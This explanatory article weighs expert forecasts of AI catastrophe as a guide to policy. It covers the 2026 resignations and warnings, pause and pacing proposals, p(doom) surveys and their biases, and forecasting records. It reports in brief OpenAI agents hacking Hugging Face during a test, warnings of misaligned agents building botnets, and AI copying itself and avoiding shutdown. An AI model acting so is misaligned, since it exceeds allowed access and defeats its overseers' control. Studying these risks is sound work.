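# Expert opinion on AI risk as a guide to policy

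## What does relying on experts about AI risk involve?

Expert opinion on AI risk consists of the warnings, probability estimates and policy proposals that people who build or study artificial intelligence present to governments and the public. Many of these experts think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and some also ask for laws, treaties or slower development. Governments routinely rely on specialists to license drugs or certify aircraft. Relying on experts is harder with AI because the systems that worry AI experts most do not exist yet, and because much of their advice concerns law, diplomacy and economics, fields in which few AI researchers have trained.

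### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the mathematician Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. In his announcement, carried by International Business Times in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field.

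Both men said that current models are not an extinction threat. Financial Express's *'AI could kill all humans'* noted that Hubinger was giving a personal view, with no official Anthropic estimate behind it. Coxon's account of what colleagues fear in private is hearsay to an outsider, though Hubinger's reply confirms it for one senior person. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

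On 16 September Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and his research on neural networks underlies current AI. Asked afterwards how long Congress had to set up safeguards, he answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, the host, had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026).

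Lawmakers have cited such statements as grounds for legislation. On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders justified the bill by saying that the companies' own leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology. Common Dreams reported that in November he cited Hinton in support of the pause and the ban, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists had to warn Congress before it regulated the industry. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said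 coordinated pacing of development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

President Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. According to Business Today, David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, said that companies that consider their unreleased models dangerous should slow down themselves, without involving the government.

### Experts, forecasters and p(doom)

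A domain expert is someone with recognised knowledge of a subject, whatever their forecasting record. Hinton is an expert on the design of neural networks, Hubinger on how trained models behave under test, and Coxon on the training itself. A superforecaster is someone selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. A person can be both, but being one is not evidence of being the other.

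An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control. People in the field informally call someone's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe their p(doom). Speakers mean different events and time frames, so their figures are hard to compare. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Hinton's 10% to 20% is for human extinction within three decades, according to Common Dreams. The physicist Max Tegmark told a panel that the risk of "civilizational collapse" from unregulated AI was probably a lot higher than 20%, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. Unlike extinction, such a collapse could leave survivors.

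The period a forecast covers matters as much as the event it describes. If the yearly risk were constant, which neither Hubinger nor Hinton claims, a 10% chance over ten years would become 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over thirty. That is above the top of Hinton's range, although a newspaper could fairly report that both men put the risk at "10% or more".

### Four questions inside one piece of advice

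"Listen to the experts" runs together four questions:

- Capability: what will AI systems be able to do, and when?
- Harm: what damage would follow if they could do it?
- Policy: which measure would reduce that damage?
- Value: is the reduction worth what the measure costs?

The September statements address different questions. Hinton told reporters that predictions for superintelligence had shrunk from 30 or 50 years to a few, which is a claim about capability. Hubinger's 10% estimate is about harm, since it includes a guess at what such a system would do and whether anyone could stop it. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, which is a policy proposal. Kennedy said after the briefing that even a 1% chance of AI becoming an independent species superior to humans would deserve serious attention. That is a value judgment, because measurement can't determine how much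 risk is enough to deserve attention.

The kind of harm an expert expects also affects which policies make sense. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told AFP in a report carried by Gulf News that a future system might spread new pathogens or hack nuclear early-warning systems. But he thinks human misuse, such as an AI-enabled terror attack, is the higher risk for the next year or two. Making a system refuse to help a terrorist with a virus takes different safeguards from keeping it from escaping its developer, and a government with limited time has to decide how much effort to put into each.

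### A halt to frontier training

Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, proposed in November that companies immediately stop training frontier models, the most capable models of the day. He also proposed that governments negotiate a deal with China to make the stop international. Coxon's temporary ban is similar.

Coxon is clearly an expert on AI capabilities. He worked on pretraining at two leading companies and can report firsthand how quickly the models improved, but predicting future improvement takes another skill, which he may or may not have.

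Whether a halt would reduce the harm depends mostly on questions outside Coxon's profession, so he is close to being a layman on the policy. Somebody has to define the training that must stop, and then detect it in data centres whose owners may prefer to hide it. Each company has to believe that its rivals have stopped too. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes an industry in which no lab can risk slowing down alone. Governments need an agreement with China, or a plan for proceeding without one. The halt would presumably end at some point, and the chips and research ideas accumulated in the meantime could then make AI development faster than it was before. An arms-control inspector or a competition lawyer knows more about much of this than a pretraining researcher does.

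Some parts of the policy question are technical. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. That is an estimate of how fast the research can move, and people in his position are as well placed as anyone to make it. Engineers also have to judge whether a developer can keep a working off switch, as a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require. Still, people with technical knowledge favor different remedies even when they share most of the same worry. Russell wants a licensing regime like those for aviation and medicine, Amodei wants a slower pace under outside inspection, and Coxon is open to a temporary ban.

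The value question would remain even if everyone agreed on the rest. Suppose everyone agreed that a two-year halt would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A patient in the father's position would die because of the halt, while much of the benefit would go to people not yet born. For Trump, the harm of a halt is losing ground to China. It is hard to see why an AI researcher's view on how to weigh these things should count for more than anyone else's.

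Some people who accept that AI is dangerous object to who is making the decisions about it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but says that Amodei's company is winning the race and should not set its speed. Fithian wants democratic government, not the industry, to set the agenda.

### From warning to proposing

Public statements by AI scientists have moved, unevenly, from describing a danger to recommending what to do about it. An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause. That same year, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. The signatories took a position on harm and, by ranking it beside those two threats,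 made a value judgment, but they did not recommend a policy.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had organised the pause letter, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions closely follow the division above, with scientists judging safety and the public judging whether it wants superintelligence at all. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the statement, as did Richard Branson and Prince Harry, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000 names, which shows wide support but is weak evidence of the balance of opinion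 among researchers. Signatories also disagreed about what they had asked for. Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. This was a much smaller request than the one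 in October 2025, and people with quite different estimates of the risk could sign it.

Amodei's essay followed in September, days after Coxon's resignation. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and in July OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, while working on a test. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, set out his plan. Each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to its work; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress; and democratic governments would try to coordinate with other countries. He said that pacing does not mean halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

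In November, Amodei added principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also rejected the idea that AI is a roll of dice with fixed odds of disaster, since the choices of developers and governments change the odds. If he is right, any p(doom) estimate depends on a guess about policy, and the estimate may fall because governments acted on it. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned the same month that humanity may lose control of self-improving AI, and called for the industry to take "meaningfully different actions". Fithian noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it do so.

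### How to grade a forecast

Warnings of this kind raise the question of how well the people who issue them predict events. Forecasters commonly check this in two ways, both of which require comparing predictions with what happened.

Calibration means that a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

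A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Let p be the probability the forecaster gave the event, and let o equal 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − o)². The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Lower scores are better under both rules.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
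| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is q and a forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. The expected logarithmic penalty is also lowest when p = q. The Brier penalty for a single forecast never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the forecaster approaches certainty in the wrong answer.

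Neither rule is much use for judging a forecast of extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If it does not, a person who said 10% scores 0.01 and a person who said 1% scores 0.0001, but one outcome cannot show which of them judged the evidence better. Graders have to use predictions about nearer and smaller events instead, and many warnings are worded too loosely for that. For example, Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months misaligned agents *could* create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave a timeframe but no probability, so neither rule can score his warning.

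### The critics' three objections

Critics of expert-led policy say that forecasts of AI's capabilities and harms are too unreliable to base laws on. They also say that AI experts have the wrong expertise for making policy, because knowing how to build or test a model does not teach anyone how to write a statute or a treaty. A third objection is that planners overrate their ability to foresee how a large scheme will work once other people respond to it. Someone can doubt the forecasts and still want regulation. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific", and in the same interview he urged governments not to sit on their hands.

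## What do experts say about the risk, and why do they disagree?

The percentages that Abbass called unscientific come from individuals such as Hinton and from surveys. The median expert (the one in the middle when all the answers are ranked) puts the risk at 5%, 10% or 25%, depending on the survey. Much of that variation comes from whom the organisers invited and how they worded the question.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent one questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to suppose that machines would someday do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% probability among five possible outcomes for humanity. People who had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, gave "existential catastrophe" 24% on average. The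 most-cited AI authors gave it 8%, and members of a Greek AI association gave it 6%. The average across all respondents was 18%, but 65% of the Oxford conference-goers replied and only 10% of the Greek association's members did. Weighting the four groups equally gives an average of 14%.

### What the main surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known series of surveys. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The group collected its latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results.

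*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, 272 specialists anonymously rated 24 kinds of AI risk, read one another's reasons and could change their ratings. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders polled the attendees.

| Survey | Fielded | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
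| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 authors from two AI conferences | Chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" from human-level AI | 5% |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | Chance that AI advances lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues, of whom 1,321 saw this wording | Same as 2022 | 5% |
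| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six venues, some of whom saw this wording | Same as 2022 | 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 specialists | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years, for each of 24 risks | Means only: 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" |
| Safety leaders' meeting | February 2026 | 59 attendees | Chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | 25% |

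The safety leaders' 25% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, because few people attend a meeting on existential risk unless they already think the risk is serious. The question also didn't mention AI, so a respondent could have counted nuclear war or a pandemic. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and said such a future might not be bad.

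The Delphi panel estimated the chances of smaller disasters. Its "catastrophic" level began at about a million deaths, $100 billion in losses (less than Hurricane Katrina cost), or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards, and gave five of them more than 10% even with practical safeguards in place. The risks overlap, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice. The percentages are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that the panel came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. That makes it a better source on social harms than a poll of engineers, but its numbers are not estimates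 of p(doom).

Estimates from smaller samples vary even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, but people who choose to attend such an event are also hardly typical. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss in an interview with the nonprofit Palisade Research, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are unrepresentative.

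Answers to an open-ended survey question give a very different impression. Portfolio reports that in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance from day to day.

### How AI Impacts finds its experts

To survey AI researchers, AI Impacts tries to write to everyone who published at certain leading venues in a given year. In 2022 it used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three conferences and a journal. It looks up the researchers' email addresses, offers most of them $50 to take part, and sends several reminders. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

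About 15% of the people invited in 2023 answered at least one question. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and heard from 2,052 people, or 10%. Removing those invited by mistake left 1,580. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The survey is therefore most likely to miss people in jobs like Coxon's or Hubinger's.

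Researchers probably did become more worried, but by much less than the rise in the median from 5% to 10% suggests. Over the same period, the mean for the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of them change their minds. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2024 answers, with the extinction wordings combined, the share was 51%.

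The latest answers are also nearly two years old. Researchers gave them long before the Hugging Face attack and this autumn's resignations, and nobody has surveyed the same population since.

### What the wording does

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different wordings of a question, so any large difference between the answers should come from the wording. Its 2023 survey had three versions of the extinction question. The first asked about AI advances in general and the second added a limit of 100 years. Both had medians of 5%. The third asked about the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction, and its median was 10%.

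Those medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. A plausible explanation is that naming a cause helps people imagine the outcome, which makes it seem more probable. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. The effect is small here, since both figures are low but far from zero.

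The effect on dates is far larger. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and they gave this a 50% chance by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098, 56 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job as well, and the date for occupations should, if anything, be earlier.

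Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so wide. AI Impacts wrote of the 2023 results that the two questions had always produced very different answers. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of nurses and plumbers, while "task" makes them think of benchmarks. The gap matters for policy because a government might hurry to prepare for 2042 but leave 2098 to its successors, and both dates came from the same pool of researchers. Quoting only one date hides how much the forecast depends on which question was asked.

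The dates given for tasks have also moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical, so a change in wording can't explain the trend, but the 2023 survey drew from six venues instead of two, which changed the pool of respondents. The trend is better evidence than any single date because a bias that stays the same in every survey largely cancels out when the dates are compared.

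### Scientific American's criticism and Grace's replies

The 2023 results led to headlines about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* then collected objections from researchers, including some whom AI Impacts had invited to take the survey. Grace answered a few of the objections in that article and wrote longer replies in October 2025.

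Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. He is right about some of the questions, but the three versions of the extinction question don't include that assumption, so a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible could answer 0%.

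Dietterich also complained more broadly that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat. Grace replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. That precaution is sensible but doesn't remove the problem, because asking for a percentage suggests that the answer is big enough to state as one. In one experiment, which AI Impacts discusses, researchers told people that the chance of being killed by lightning is about 1 in 300,000 and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Those people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than others had.

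Grace answers that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also knows of only one such result. Her argument rules out rounding as the explanation, but many respondents may still have no stable number in mind and take a cue from the question. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would be more useful than further argument.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because its questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Grace largely concedes the point, writing that it is unclear which "extremely bad outcomes" people imagine and that some respondents described dangers other than extinction. This limits how far legislators can use the answers, because someone who fears an engineered virus and someone who fears an AI-assisted dictatorship may both answer 5%,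 even though the two dangers call for different laws.

Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the AI Impacts survey leaves out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. This is a fair criticism of the word "experts" in the headlines, because people who study AI's effects on society have at least as much claim to be experts on harm as people who design image classifiers. Adding them probably wouldn't move the median much, since those conferences are far smaller than NeurIPS, but AI Impacts could report their answers separately. Mitchell also guessed that junior researchers are more likely to reply. Grace reports differences by gender and where people studied, but gives no figure for seniority, so Mitchell may be right.

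Several critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has made AI risk a priority. Grace says such money is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any funder. She also says much of it goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias. Even a motive to slant the survey wouldn't prove the results wrong. The survey's wording and 2023 data are public, so a critic who suspects a slanted question can point to it, as Dietterich did.

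The most serious objection to the surveys is that most people invited did not answer, about 85% in 2023 and about 90% in the latest round. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is. Grace points out that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get about a 10% response, but a typical response rate can still produce a biased sample.

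Her other evidence is better. Of the people who started the survey, 95% reached the final page. Among those who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have filled in a survey because they were alarmed about it, so this is strong evidence against the theory that activists produced the result.

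It's weaker evidence about the people who refused. Dietterich had clearly thought about AI risk, but he declined because he disliked the questions. Leaving the enthusiasts out of the sample doesn't correct for the absence of people like him. In 2024 Grace's team let non-respondents say why they had declined. Two of the twelve who answered cited what they thought the research would lead to, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve answers out of many thousands are too few to show how common that motive is. Selection could also work in the other direction, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

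A calculation helps to show how much this could matter. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest. Let s be the share of respondents who give at least a 10% risk, and k be how many times likelier they are to reply. The true share among everyone invited is then

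s / (s + k(1 − s)).

In the latest survey s is 0.51, so if k is 3, the true share is 0.51 / (0.51 + 1.47), or about 26%. The real median would then be below 10%, and the news reports would have been wrong about the typical researcher. But about a quarter of the field would still think there was at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction. No one has shown that k is as high as 3, and Grace's test with people who had thought little about the subject suggests that it is lower.

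Dietterich's last point was that most respondents are not doing careful risk analysis. Grace agrees that the answers are rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. She makes the more modest claim that the survey disproves what people used to say, that nobody who works on AI takes the existential risk seriously. She is right about this, and none of the criticisms undermines that claim.

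### A survey figure on television

In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence with current methods, cited the survey on TVW, a public affairs television channel. According to TVW, he said the median researcher saw a roughly 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it".

The 10% figure is correct for the latest survey, but it covers more than extinction. AI Impacts asked about extinction *or* similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, so a person who expects humans to survive under the control of machines would count that outcome too. Grace warns against shortening the result to a risk of extinction, and thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability people assign. The median chance that AI "kills us all" could therefore be well under 10%, though the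 survey results don't show how far under.

Scher also added the phrase "if we keep building it", which wasn't in the question. Some respondents may expect governments to step in, and would have given a higher number if asked to assume that nobody will. This addition may therefore make the risk sound smaller, while his other change makes it sound greater than the answers support. It would be more accurate to say that, of the tenth of invited researchers who replied in late 2024, about half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad.

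The same respondents disagreed about what to do. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share wanting a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%. Far more of them, 72%, favoured giving AI safety research more priority. While 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Anyone who cites the survey in favour of a pause should mention these results too. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and almost 40% wanted the most advanced AI development to slow down. But that sample is too small and too different from AI Impacts' to show that opinion has shifted.

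Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and their median answer was also 10%. This adds no independent evidence, because the models were probably repeating what people, including survey researchers, wrote in the text they were trained on.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Different samples and wordings explain why surveys disagree with each other, but not why people who answer the same question in the same survey disagree so much. Of the 1,321 researchers who saw the general wording in 2023, the middle 90% gave answers from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk. In a separate forecasting tournament, domain experts and superforecasters also differed by roughly a factor of ten.

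Experts may disagree partly because they have read different things. For *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with the main ideas of AI safety and how they reacted to arguments about the danger. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned respondents tended to know the fewest AI safety ideas. Field found that opinions fell roughly into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may not be able to control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

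Ignorance of the arguments probably accounts for a modest part of the disagreement. The sample of 111 people is small, and the link between reading and worry could run either way, since people who find the danger plausible will read more about it than people who find it silly. Knowing a theory's vocabulary also doesn't make the theory true. In Grace's larger survey, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave only somewhat higher risk estimates than people who had thought little, which is some evidence against ignorance as the explanation.

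Experts' views also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased systems, so they may know something that academics don't. They may also be influenced by colleagues who expect rapid progress. Interviews with 25 people can't show which of these matters more.

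Experts disagree about whether AGI already exists. In the Cybernews poll, 22% thought it did, while 52% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. People who disagree about when the dangerous kind of system will arrive, or whether it already has, will disagree about the risk even when they agree about what such a system would do.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought the two sides together in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work jointly to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which involved 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and made forecasts. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's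 mind about the risk.

Opinions hardly changed. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so the worried group's median was still more than 150 times as high. These medians are weak evidence of what experts in general think, because the organisers had picked people for their opposing views. But the experiment shows that misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed, since after weeks of discussion each side could describe the other's arguments and still rejected them.

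The two groups also made similar forecasts for the next few years, so events soon after the experiment were unlikely to prove either side wrong. The best crux they found was whether, by 2030, independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

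The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive and spread slowly enough for people to notice problems and respond, while the worried group expected people to have much less time.

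They also disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. Because humanity has survived every technology so far, the sceptics wanted strong evidence before giving extinction more than a tiny probability. The worried group thought that building something more capable than people has no real precedent, so past survival is weak evidence about its risks. More data about current AI models won't quickly settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about how much such data should count.

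## How accurate have expert forecasts been?

Experts' record of forecasting AI is short and mixed, and almost all of it concerns what AI systems can do rather than the damage they might cause. This limits its use for choosing between the worried group and the sceptics if data about current models can't settle their argument.

### When knowledge improves prediction

From the 1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He usually asked them whether something, such as a country's budget deficit, would go up, go down or stay about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts were on average about as accurate as someone who gave every answer a one-in-three chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent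 trends. They also did no better in their own specialties than well-informed people from other fields.

The political experts forecast better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so knowledge helped up to a point. Experts who combined several explanations and often changed their minds were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big idea. Those whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate. Politics may be harder to predict than computing, but the last finding is a reason for caution about AI too, because the public mostly hears the forecasts that make good headlines.

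Daniel Kahneman studied errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters who could size up a burning building in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists tried to work out why their opinions of experts differed so much. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fires behave fairly regularly, and a commander who misjudges one finds out within minutes. An analyst who predicts that a government will fall in ten years has neither advantage. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, since people feel sure of their intuitions whether or not these conditions hold.

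Of the four questions in the opening section, the one about capability comes closest to meeting the conditions. Language models have improved fairly smoothly as developers trained them with more data and computing power, and a researcher who guesses how well the next model will do on a test learns the answer within months. Forecasts that look as far ahead as the 2040s take so much longer to check that nobody can get feedback on many of them in a lifetime.

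Whether experts can learn to predict harm depends on the size of the disaster. A computer security specialist sees many attacks and can learn which ones succeed, but nobody has had practice at predicting human extinction, and there is no way to measure skill at it. Policy gives slow and confusing feedback, because a law may take years to have an effect and many other things change in the meantime. Most AI researchers have had little practice at predicting how well a law or a safeguard will work. The conditions for learning from experience don't apply to value judgments, since no later event can prove that someone was wrong to care more about today's patients than about future generations.

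Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, so an expert could still earn trust with an explicit model that other people can check, but most p(doom) figures are closer to intuitions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is the largest test so far of how well people forecast subjects that matter for existential risk. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which Tetlock co-wrote, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects.

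The organisers couldn't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they paid for arguments that persuaded other participants, accurate forecasts of smaller events, and good guesses of other people's answers. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander noted on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that the experts and superforecasters agreed closely where good data existed, as with global warming. They disagreed about events without precedent. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 (leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive) was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

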